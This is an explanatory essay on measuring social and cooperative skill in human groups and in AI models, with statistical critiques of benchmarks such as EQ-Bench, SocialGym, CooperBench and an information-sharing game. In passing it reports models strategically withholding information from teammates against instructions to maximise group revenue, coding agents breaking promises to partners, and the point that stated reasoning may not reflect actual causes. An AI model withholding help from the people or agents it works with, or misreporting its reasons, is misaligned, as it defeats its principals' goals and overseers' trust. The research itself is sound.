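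In the first study by Woolley's team, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed text. Scores on every pair of tasks correlated positively, at an average of 0.28. One factor, which the team called collective intelligence, or *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance. In a second study of 152 groups, it accounted for 44 per cent. These figures include some variance specific to single tasks, which is why five tasks that all correlated at 0.28 would give a figure as high as 42 per cent. When only the variance shared between tasks was counted, the factor accounted for 31 per cent in the first study and 35 per cent in the second.

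The groups in the first study also played checkers against a computer. Their results correlated at 0.52 with their *c* scores and at 0.18 with their members' average IQ. The IQ correlation was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that average IQ doesn't matter, because with 40 groups a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant. In the second study, people who worked alone on an architectural design problem tended to do better if they had higher IQs (a correlation of 0.33), but a group's average IQ again correlated at only 0.18 with its result.

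Across both studies, these characteristics went with a higher or lower *c*:

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Members' average IQ | 0.15 |
| Highest IQ in the group | 0.19 |
| Members' average score on the Eyes Test | 0.26 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Uneven speaking turns (some groups only) | −0.41 |

The link with the share of women came largely from women's higher scores on the Eyes Test, which asks people to judge states of mind from photographs of eyes. The study's figures are too imprecise to establish that social sensitivity matters more to a group than IQ, though many readers drew that conclusion. Each figure has a margin of error of at least 0.14 either way.

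It is also unclear what the Eyes Test contributed. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* compared groups that met face to face with groups that communicated only by typed text, and the test predicted *c* equally well in both, even though members of the text groups couldn't see one another's eyes. A broader understanding of other minds could explain the result, but so could vocabulary, which also affects Eyes Test scores.

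### Doubts about the group factor

Marcus Credé, a critic of the research on emotionally intelligent leaders, re-examined six of these samples with Garett Howardson. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), they concluded that the general factor explained little of the variance in many of the tasks. In the first study's table, for example, the *c* score correlated at 0.86 with the groups' pattern puzzles and 0.80 with their typing, but at 0.38 with brainstorming and 0.42 with moral judgment, even though all these tasks had gone into *c*.

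They also suspected that some groups hadn't tried. Credé's example comes from a press release about their work, which Medical Xpress published under the wrong headline, *Breast cancer treatments today—and tomorrow* (2017). Groups had ten minutes to think of uses for a brick and got a point for each, however impractical, yet at least one group scored zero. A few groups that did badly on every task because they weren't trying would make scores on the tasks correlate without any shared ability. In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the data did not support this explanation and that the critics had misread the evidence on how strongly the tasks related to the factor.

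In the 2021 comparison *g versus c*, every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor, *c*, succeeded, and every independent attempt failed at least in part. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. Average IQ correlated at only 0.06 in the studies that had measured it, but at 0.28 in three earlier meta-analyses of group performance. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta had reported that members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. *High-performing teams* tested that result on 85 students and found two group factors instead of one, and no link with the Eyes Test, turn-taking or the share of women.

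The largest pooled analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong evidence for a general factor of collective intelligence, *c*. Woolley was one of the researchers, so the analysis isn't the independent confirmation that critics wanted. How well a group collaborated was about twice as important in predicting *c* as its members' individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). Collaboration has an advantage as a predictor, because researchers observe it while the group is working but measure members' skill in separate tests. A later analysis with the same numbers of studies and groups, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), favours a hierarchy with collective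 memory, attention and reasoning below the general factor, much like the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model for individuals.

### Crediting one person with a group's surplus

Even if *c* is real, it belongs to the group and doesn't identify which member made the difference. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, designed an experiment to find out:

1. Each person works alone on three tasks: memorising words, pictures and stories; finding the highest value of an unknown mathematical function by trying inputs; and solving pattern puzzles like those in IQ tests.
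2. The researchers draw lots to form groups of three, and do so again until most people have worked in four different groups. Each group has one member from the top, middle and bottom third of the solo scores, so the groups start out roughly equal.
3. The groups do new versions of the same three tasks together.
4. A statistical model predicts each group's score on a task from its members' solo scores on that task.
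5. The prediction is subtracted from the actual score, and the group's average difference over the three tasks is its surplus.
6. Each person's "team player index" is the average surplus of the groups that person worked in.

In this invented example, a group's expected score is its members' average solo score plus 10. Mia and Leo both scored 60 alone.

| | Members' average solo score | Predicted group score | Actual group score | Surplus |
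|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's first group | 60 | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Mia's second group | 65 | 75 | 73 | −2 |
| Mia's third group | 55 | 65 | 72 | +7 |
| Mia's fourth group | 65 | 75 | 80 | +5 |
| Leo's first group | 60 | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Leo's second group | 60 | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Leo's third group | 60 | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Leo's fourth group | 65 | 75 | 74 | −1 |

Mia's index is 4 and Leo's is 0, though they looked almost the same after one group each. Mia's teammates get the same credit as she does for any one group, but they then join different groups, so over time the surplus is credited to whoever causes it.

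Four groups are too few to be sure about Mia. Her surpluses vary so much that her average of 4 has a standard error of about 2, and halving that error would take 16 groups. Weidmann and Deming therefore estimated how much the true indexes vary across people, rather than trying to rank individuals. They compared this estimate with those from 5,000 simulated experiments in which it made no difference who worked with whom. The estimate from the real experiment was larger than those from more than 97 per cent of the simulations.

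### How much team players add, and who they are

The final sample was 255 people in 343 groups. Having a member one standard deviation higher on the index raised a group's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 per cent of the effect of a member's solo skill at the task.

The researchers then checked which characteristics went with a high index. Gender, age, education, ethnicity and the three personality traits they measured did not. The results for IQ and the Eyes Test depended on whether they had first subtracted solo skill:

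| | Correlation with total effect on groups | Correlation with team player index |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Eyes Test | 0.30 | 0.16 |

People with higher IQs helped their groups, but almost entirely by being good at the tasks. The near-zero correlation between IQ and the index partly results from the method, because the IQ measure was the solo pattern test, and the prediction had already removed that test's effect on the groups' pattern scores. The correlation between the Eyes Test and the index is statistically significant but accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance in the index. Noise in the index lowers that figure, so the true link is probably stronger.

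Eighty-five of the groups also did a code-breaking task that was not used to calculate the index. Their members' average index did not significantly predict how well they did (0.145). A measure of social skill that combined the index with the Eyes Test predicted performance about as well as IQ (0.214 against 0.217). Weidmann and Deming's claim that social skills improve team performance about as much as IQ rests largely on this comparison, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.11. IQ alone explained 4.7 per cent of the variance in code-breaking, and adding social skill raised this to 7.4 per cent. This gain of 2.7 points is respectable compared with those for emotional intelligence tests, but it comes from one small sample and one task.

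Team players may help by making other people try harder. Groups with a strong team player rushed the pattern puzzles 5 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for other groups. In the memory task, most groups split up the material, and each member studied a different part alone. People still remembered more when their teammates had high Eyes Test scores. Credé and Howardson treated low effort as a flaw in the data, but if some people reliably get others to try harder, differences in effort are also part of what a measure of social skill should detect.

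### What the design solves and what it leaves

Tests of emotional intelligence ran into problems because someone had to decide which answers were right. This experiment scores groups on facts such as how many words they remembered, so it doesn't need a panel of experts or a majority vote. Nobody rates anyone else, which removes the halo effect. The researchers also don't need a theory of how socially skilled people behave, because a quiet listener and a brisk organiser get the same credit if their groups do equally well.

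Measuring what a person adds to a group requires random assignment. If people chose their own teammates, popular people might end up in strong groups and get credit for the groups' performance. Randomly assigning each person to several groups separates that person's effect from the luck of being in one good group.

The surplus includes anything that helps a group and that the solo tests missed, not only social skill, so errors in those tests could inflate it. Weidmann and Deming checked this in several ways, and their estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations. Their evidence that the surplus is social comes from the Eyes Test, which brings back the earlier problem that the correct answers depend on agreement.

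The method is expensive. The researchers paid $100 to everyone who completed the study, and of the 434 people who finished the solo tests, 274 came to both lab sessions. The groups were also unlike most real teams, because their members were strangers who met briefly to do simple tasks. Credé had made the same objection to the research on *c*, pointing out that people in organisations know each other, have different expertise and often have a leader. Weidmann and Deming think their simple tasks may understate the value of a team player.

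A group's score also leaves out what its members want for themselves. Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024), in *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, give the example of a researcher who wants to be first author on highly cited papers. That researcher may do better in a fragmented lab than in a cohesive one that shares authorship equally. Someone who can tell when to work with a group and when to work alone has a social ability that a surplus would not measure.

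### AI agents as standard teammates

Replacing the other members with AI agents makes the method much cheaper. The same calculation could be used to measure an AI system's surplus, but *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) used AI only for the followers. Each of 249 people led six groups of three humans and six groups of three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The task was a hidden profile, a puzzle in which every member has some clues that the others lack. The leader questioned the followers by text chat, then divided 100 points among five possible answers according to how likely each seemed.

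Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI agents. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error. After the researchers controlled for typing speed, fluid reasoning and solo skill at the puzzle, the corrected correlation was 0.69. The AI version cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version.

Spearman's correction raises the correlation between the two tests from 0.67 to 0.81, which implies an average reliability of about 0.83. Six groups were therefore enough to measure a leader quite precisely, probably because the leader has far more influence than an ordinary member and submits the answer alone. But both tests used the same kind of puzzle and the same text chat, so some of their agreement may come from the shared format. The study shows that AI agents can stand in for human followers in hidden profiles.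 It doesn't show that people who do well on these tests would lead well in a hospital or on a building site, and the researchers say the next step is to check the scores against real-world leadership.

Fluid reasoning was one of the strongest predictors of success with both human and AI teams, so leadership on this task is less separate from general intelligence than the team player index appeared to be. The AI version also seems to capture less of the emotional side of leadership. Leaders who expressed more positive feeling got better results from human teams, but the link was about half as strong with AI agents. Skill at recognising emotions in faces also predicted success slightly less well with the agents (0.37 against 0.45), though that difference could be due to chance.

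Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann studied a different partnership in 2025, in which one person solves problems with an AI system. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), they used item response theory, which estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions a person gets right, to separate the AI's ability, the person's ability alone, and the person's ability when working with the AI. A model with separate solo and collaborative abilities predicted the answers better than a model with a single ability, by about five standard errors. Theory of mind predicted how well people worked with the AI but not how well they worked alone.

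Copying the AI's answers doesn't explain the results, because it would help only on questions the AI could solve by itself, and people who gained most on those questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI couldn't solve (correlation 0.80). The two human abilities may still be closely related, since a model with two traits can fit better than a model with one even if the traits correlate strongly. Riedl and Weidmann also estimated that a person with a theory-of-mind score of zero gets no benefit from the AI, but the uncertainty range, from −0.84 to 0.70, includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit.

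## AI social benchmarks and general capability

AI researchers now also test the social skill of language models, the systems behind chatbots. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, run on many models. Models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on most others, much as people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. This common dimension is general capability, and a social benchmark has to measure something different from it, as a social test for people must with *g*.

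Each model counts as a single test-taker, so a study of ten models has the statistical weight of a study of ten people.

### Definitions for machines

In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) extend Thorndike's definition of social intelligence from people to agents of any kind, including animals and machines. They define social intelligence as performance among other agents. Cooperative social intelligence is the ability to perform best when other agents share the same rewards, and competitive social intelligence is the ability to perform best when others compete for those rewards. Under this definition, an agent that is friendly but performs badly isn't socially intelligent.

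Their formula is a weighted average. It takes the reward an agent can expect in each environment with each possible line-up of other agents, multiplies it by the weights of that environment and line-up, and adds up the results. Someone has to choose the weights, and the choice can decide who wins. In this invented example, other agents hardly matter in the puzzle but matter a great deal in the handover task:

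| | Reward in puzzle | Reward in handover task | Score if the puzzle counts for 80% | Score if the puzzle counts for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Second agent | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Which of two agents counts as more socially intelligent can change with the weights used. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept this, and say that the difference between social and general intelligence depends on which environments and agents the tester picks. They also warn that putting other agents into a task doesn't make it a social test, because the task may still mostly require other abilities.

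Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, made cooperation a research target in its own right. They wanted AI research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and complained that the field had concentrated on games such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They list four things that cooperation requires, and illustrate them with self-driving cars:

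- **Understanding**: realising that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen the car.
- **Communication**: warning the cars behind about debris on the road.
- **Commitment**: making a credible promise to cross a lane and not stay in it.
- **Institutions**: rules that make drivers as a whole better off, such as congestion pricing.

Commitment and institutions depend partly on contracts, hardware and laws, so no score for a single model can cover everything on the list. Cooperative intelligence is a narrower term for what the model itself contributes, its ability to achieve good joint outcomes with other agents or people. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research to improve it, but warns that a better understanding of other agents also helps with deception and manipulation. If cooperative intelligence simply grew with general capability, this research would add much less.

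### An emotional test that tracked a knowledge test

The first AI result to resemble the George Washington test's came from *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023). Paech wrote 60 questions about short, tense dialogues generated by GPT-4. The model under test rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions, and the scoring compares its ratings with Paech's own. If the model rates a critic 6 for offended, 0 for empathetic, 7 for confident and 7 for dismissive, the scoring rescales these to add up to 10, giving 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. Paech's answers are 1, 0, 4 and 5, so the differences total 4 and the model gets 6 points out of 10. The rescaling corrects for a habit of rating everything high, one of the problems Cronbach found in the empathy scores.

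Paech tested 25 models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. For 16 of them he also had scores on MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.97, so they shared 94 per cent of their variance. Hunt found a lower correlation, 0.54, between the George Washington test and an early IQ test.

A psychologist would call EQ-Bench's agreement with broad benchmarks a complete failure of discriminant validity, but Paech counted it as a success. He had listed such agreement among the properties he wanted, and argued that 60 questions about feelings could stand in for a huge exam. He may be right, but then EQ-Bench is a quick test of general capability, and its scores can't also be evidence of a separate emotional skill.

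EQ-Bench did much worse on convergent validity. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) had introduced a similar test, SECEU, in which models also rate four emotions. Most of the models it tested scored within the normal human range. Across the nine models with scores on both tests in Paech's paper, the correlation is only about 0.22. Paech attributes this to SECEU, which put OpenAI's small, early Curie model slightly above the average person. SECEU used a form of consensus scoring, which he thinks limited how well it could measure high ability. He may be right, but EQ-Bench still correlated far more strongly with an exam on law, science and history than with another test of emotional understanding.

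The correlation of 0.97 is also partly due to the choice of models. The weakest of the 16 scored 27 per cent on MMLU and the strongest 86 per cent. Mixing weak models with strong ones raises correlations, whereas the restricted range in Guilford's military samples lowered them. Among the ten models that scored above 59 per cent on MMLU, the correlation in Paech's data is about 0.86, which is still very high but leaves 26 per cent of the variance unshared instead of 6 per cent.

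### Scoring above people

Newer models outscore people on some written tests of social judgment. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 137 items set in everyday Chinese situations, each of which asks the test-taker to rank three possible responses from best to worst. Only a fully correct ranking counts, so guessing would earn about 17 per cent. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus averaged 75.1 per cent, against 70.4 per cent for 14 adults with at least an undergraduate education. Communication was the weakest area for both models and people.

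Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SOCIALEVAL*, found the reverse with 19 older models, among them GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories, and the model chose the main character's remarks, trying to reach a goal such as escaping a bully. The best model reached the goal less often than the average person, by 23.8 percentage points in Chinese and 17.2 in English. On separate questions about which remark showed a given interpersonal skill, the gap was only 3.2 points in Chinese and 4.6 in English. The models markedly preferred kind and positive remarks, even when these led to failure.

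The two results don't contradict each other, since the models and tasks differ. Neither shows that social ability is separate from general capability. A model can beat the average person on a social test because it is good at tests in general, and scores on written questions about social life have overlapped with verbal ability since the 1920s. Comparing models with one another would provide better evidence, but five models are too few for that. Chen and colleagues report that larger open models (those whose developers publish them for anyone to run) scored higher on both tasks, as we would expect if the scores mostly followed general capability.

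### Werewolves, bribes and bargaining

Games avoid the problem of the answer key because their rules decide who wins. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games against one another. Three were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other seven were open models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, three from the Gemma 3 family and four from the Qwen family. The researchers used the results to calculate chess-style ratings, which rise more for wins over stronger opponents.

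They then compared the ratings with scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning and two multiple-choice tests of theory of mind:

| Type of game | Correlation with the four tests | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles (e.g. villagers try to identify secret werewolves) | 0.76 to 0.90 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Simple strategic choices (e.g. Prisoner's Dilemma) | 0.38 to 0.58 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
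| Economic (e.g. bargaining over a sum) | −0.09 to 0.41 | 0.68 |

Hidden-role games require long conversations and inferences about who is lying, and the models that reasoned best won them. The theory-of-mind tests correlated slightly more strongly with performance in these games (0.87 and 0.90) than the general tests did (0.76 and 0.81), but with ten models the difference could easily be due to chance.

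The economic ratings correlate only weakly with outside tests, and unreliable ratings don't explain why. Even if the outside tests were perfectly reliable, Spearman's correction would raise the highest correlation only from 0.41 to about 0.50. But this is doubtful evidence that social skill is separate from general capability, because the economic rating rests on just two competitive games and it's unclear what they measure. In the bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81 per cent of offers that gave it less than half. It gained something each time, but its opponent gained more, so it lost ground in the ratings. Accepting such offers doesn't clearly show a lack of social skill, since a person who turns down 40 per cent of a windfall gets nothing.

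The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, may also have played one game well without understanding the situation better than other models. It came last overall but first in Sheriff, a smuggling game in which merchants can bribe an inspector to let their bags through. Most merchants who offer a bribe are carrying contraband, and Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84 per cent of the bribed bags. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o more often took the bribe, which earned them more gold than an inspection would but left the smuggler further ahead.

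He and colleagues also measured secret-keeping. In Chameleon, most players know a secret word and have to hint at it without giving it away to the one player who doesn't. In one game, players run by GPT-5-mini hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them said in open discussion that all the clues pointed to rugby. Across the ten models, secret-keeping in two games correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with one of the theory-of-mind tests, at 0.76 and 0.65 with a test of respect for private information, and at only 0.34 to 0.51 with the general tests. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske wanted, and the study's best evidence for a social skill that general tests miss, but nobody has yet repeated the comparison with more models.

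None of these correlations covers cooperation, because the ratings come from the 18 competitive games. The researchers scored the four cooperation and coordination games separately.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and what they have in common

Social benchmarks may not be the only ones that fail to separate from general capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 families. The smallest model had half a billion parameters and the largest open one had 685 billion. They sorted the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure, using four capability concepts (including knowledge and reasoning) and seven safety concepts (including bias and refusal). After dropping eight benchmarks with unusable scores, they ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 and correlated the rankings.

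Scores on two reasoning benchmarks often agreed no more with each other than with scores on a knowledge benchmark, though they should agree more if knowledge and reasoning are different abilities. Summarisation was the only capability concept distinct from the others.

In a second check, the researchers predicted whether a model would get individual questions right, first from one ability score covering two benchmarks and then from a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores improved the accuracy index, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks.

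The scoring format mattered more than the concept being tested. The study distinguishes multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that another AI model grades. When the researchers predicted how closely two benchmarks would agree, a shared format had a weight of 0.275 and a shared concept 0.138. When they split the formats only into AI-graded and everything else, format's weight rose to 0.526 and the concept's fell to about zero. This is another case of method variance, and it could affect social benchmarks, many of which use an AI model as the judge. Two of them could agree closely because their judges give high scores to the same kind of answer.

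The bias benchmark BBQ resembles the early social tests in that model rankings on its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype or because it reasons carelessly about missing information.

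Desai and colleagues left out every task with more than one turn to save computing costs, so the study provides no direct evidence about cooperation. They also did not remove the general dimension before looking for narrower ones. Spearman's critics found verbal and spatial abilities in the correlations that *g* did not explain, and the same method might reveal narrower abilities in AI models. The researchers suggest trying it in future work.

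Refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones did separate sharply. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Scoring the two separately improved the accuracy index by 0.062, several times the gain for reasoning and knowledge. But the models differ here in caution, which is closer to a temperament than to an ability.

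### Two agents worse than one

The case for a separate cooperative skill rests on studies in which capable models work together badly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent adds a different feature to the same program. The two features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code, so the agents need to message each other about who will change what. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test both features. For comparison, one agent adds both features alone.

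Researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two versions of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude agents succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, around half the rate of one agent working alone. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about what they would change, and wrongly assumed they knew what their partner was doing. Messaging reduced conflicts between the agents' changes but didn't raise the success rate.

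In CooperBench, the gap between solo and paired success rates was largest in the leading models. This could be because cooperative skill has fallen behind general capability, or because cooperation is just general capability applied to a harder task. For example, if three models succeeded alone on 50, 40 and 10 per cent of tasks, and working in pairs halved every rate, the strongest would lose 25 percentage points and the weakest 5, but solo and paired scores would still correlate perfectly. CooperBench shows that working with a partner makes coding harder for these agents. Evidence that it requires a different ability would have to come from models ranking differently in pairs than alone, and five models give little opportunity for that.

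### Free help, and eight models

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed nearly all the difficulty from the task. Ten agents, all copies of one model, play 20 rounds. They hold 100 pieces of information between them, and each agent always has two tasks that need four particular pieces. A public list shows who holds what. Agents face no penalty for asking for a piece or sending one, and the sender keeps its own copy. Every agent is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asks for the pieces it needs, always sends the pieces others ask for and submits its work at once completes about 204 tasks.

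The eight models, all from 2025, fell well short of that. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of the program's total, o3-mini reached 50 per cent, and OpenAI's more capable o3 reached only 17 per cent. The researchers found a correlation of 0.16 between these results and scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They concluded that capability does not predict cooperation.

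Eight models are too few to support so firm a conclusion. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation with *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which gives 0.161. The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), or 0.447 for eight models, so the 95 per cent range for *z* is 0.161 ± 0.877. Converted back, the range for the correlation is about −0.6 to 0.8. More capable models could therefore be much worse cooperators, or capability and cooperation could be unrelated, or they could be as strongly related as many accepted mental abilities are to each other. (The same calculation gives a range of roughly −0.3 to 0.8 for the 0.41 in SocialGym's economic games.) The eight models were also probably closer together in general capability than EQ-Bench's 16, which would lower the correlation.

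A second experiment in the same study is more informative. The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. With requests automated, a model only has to send what others ask for. With sending automated, it only has to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. The figures are percentages of the simple program's total:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sending automated |
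|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The last two columns contain a double dissociation. o3 did almost perfectly when sending was automated, but completed hardly anything when the outcome depended on its sharing. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting. As with patients, this shows that a model can be good at either skill and poor at the other, but not how closely the two are related across models in general. Competence here also means skill at this one game, not general capability.

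The o3-mini figure casts some doubt on the middle column. When agents made their own requests, o3-mini's copies truthfully answered about 95 per cent of them, but with automated requests they reached only 17 per cent of the program's total. A model that usually helps when asked may handle a large number of requests badly, and the experiment would record this as unwillingness to share.

In other cases, the models seem to have been unwilling rather than unable to cooperate. The weaker performers often gave strategic reasons for withholding information in their written reasoning, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. Paying the sender a small bonus for each truthful answer also led models that had been withholding information to cooperate. These models could share all along but usually didn't, like supermarket cashiers who scan quickly only when timed. Typical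 performance therefore separates most clearly from capability in this study. A developer choosing models to work in a team has good reason to measure it, but the result is closer to the human finding that agreeableness is unrelated to IQ than to the discovery of another intelligence.

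## How to validate a measure of AI cooperation

Critics usually checked tests of human social skill only after the tests were in use. A researcher who wants to show that an AI model's skill at cooperation is more than general capability can plan the same checks from the start:

1. Define the ability before writing any test items.
2. Measure it in at least two formats, and measure general capability in the same formats.
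3. Remove the general dimension and see whether the cooperation scores still agree with one another.
4. Check whether the scores predict joint results with unfamiliar partners.
5. Repeat all of this on new models.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) covers more of this list than most studies. The researchers had 41 open models play six economic games, then had each model work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports. They concluded that a cooperative disposition is distinct from general ability.

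### What the score should mean

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains in many environments and with many different partners. It counts a setting as a test only if agents do well there exactly when they take up chances for mutual gain. Kumar and colleagues instead define cooperation as willingness to bear a personal cost for the group. The information sharing that Yadav and colleagues tested isn't cooperation by this definition, because helping cost nothing. The first definition describes an ability and the second something closer to a temperament, so there is little reason to expect benchmarks based on them to agree.

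The definition should also specify which scores are good. In one of Kumar's games, ten players, in two groups of five, each withdraw up to 10 tokens from a shared pool to improve their own part of the work. A group's output depends on its members' contributions multiplied together, so one poor part ruins it. Under the paper's formula, both groups fail if everyone withdraws 5 tokens and both succeed if everyone withdraws 6. Withdrawing 10 also works but wastes tokens. Kumar and colleagues used the average withdrawal as the score and found that models that withdrew less wrote better reports. A model that always withdrew 2 tokens would appear very cooperative on this measure, even though a game played by ten copies of it would always fail.

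### Capability in the same formats

If researchers measure cooperation with both a game scored by fixed rules and conversations scored by an AI judge, they also need to test capability in both ways, for example with a solo puzzle that has a fixed answer and essays scored by the same judge. If the conversation scores correlate more strongly with the essay scores than with the game scores, they more likely reflect the judge's bias than cooperation.

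Adding a second judge helps only a little. In *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026), two AI judges rated cooperative behaviour on five qualities, such as usefulness and respect for dissent. Depending on the quality, they gave the same mark 50 to 60 per cent of the time and came within one point of each other 90 to 97 per cent of the time. The marks are therefore fairly consistent, but both judges could still be rewarding long, polite replies, much as the expert and public keys for the MSCEIT could agree without either being right. The study also used keywords to count how many of four affected groups a reply mentioned, which requires no judge.

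### Removing general capability

Take two cooperation benchmarks that each correlate at 0.80 with general capability. If capability were all they had in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, just as two mental tests that share only *g* correlate at the product of their loadings. The partial correlation measures how well the two benchmarks agree once capability is removed:

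partial *r* = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with capability. When *r*₁ and *r*₂ are both 0.80, the denominator is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

| Correlation between the two benchmarks | Calculation | What remains without capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 / 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.06 / 0.36 | 0.17 |
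| 0.85 | 0.21 / 0.36 | 0.58 |

Nearly all of a raw correlation of 0.70 between the benchmarks comes from capability, even though it looks like good convergent validity. If the raw correlation is 0.85, the benchmarks share something substantial that capability doesn't explain.

An unreliable capability test can make benchmarks appear to share something besides capability. Suppose the true figures are those in the first row, where the benchmarks share only capability, but the capability test has a reliability of 0.80. Each benchmark's correlation with the test then drops to about 0.72, and the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.26 that has nothing to do with cooperation. Researchers should therefore estimate capability from many benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest using the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation.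 Researchers should leave cooperation benchmarks out of that combination, because otherwise it would absorb some of the cooperative ability they are trying to measure.

Even if a cooperation benchmark measures something beyond general capability, that something may not be cooperation. In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found two dimensions in benchmark scores, which the title of his write-up calls "general capability" and "claudiness". The name suggests that the second dimension mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Scores on two cooperation benchmarks could likewise correlate because both benchmarks favour one developer's style.

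### Counting models, not runs

The remaining correlation also has to be larger than chance would produce. With one control variable and *n* models, the standard error of the Fisher-transformed partial correlation is 1/√(*n* − 4). A partial correlation of 0.58 is therefore statistically significant with about 13 models, and one of 0.17 with about 140. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models, which would give 0.17 a 95 per cent range of about −0.11 to 0.42.

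That range is too narrow, because the 53 models came from 31 families. Two sizes of the same model share much of their training, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. With 31 independent models, the range would be about −0.21 to 0.50. Desai and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis by repeatedly drawing whole families at random and recalculating the correlations each time.

Running each model more often makes its score more precise but doesn't add test-takers. *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan physical tasks together, scored 897 runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on four kinds of coordination. Across runs, correlations between the four scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, which *CoCoBench* presents as evidence of four distinct abilities. But testing one person 897 times wouldn't show whether people with large vocabularies tend to have good memories. The low correlations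 might also mean the scores are mostly noise.

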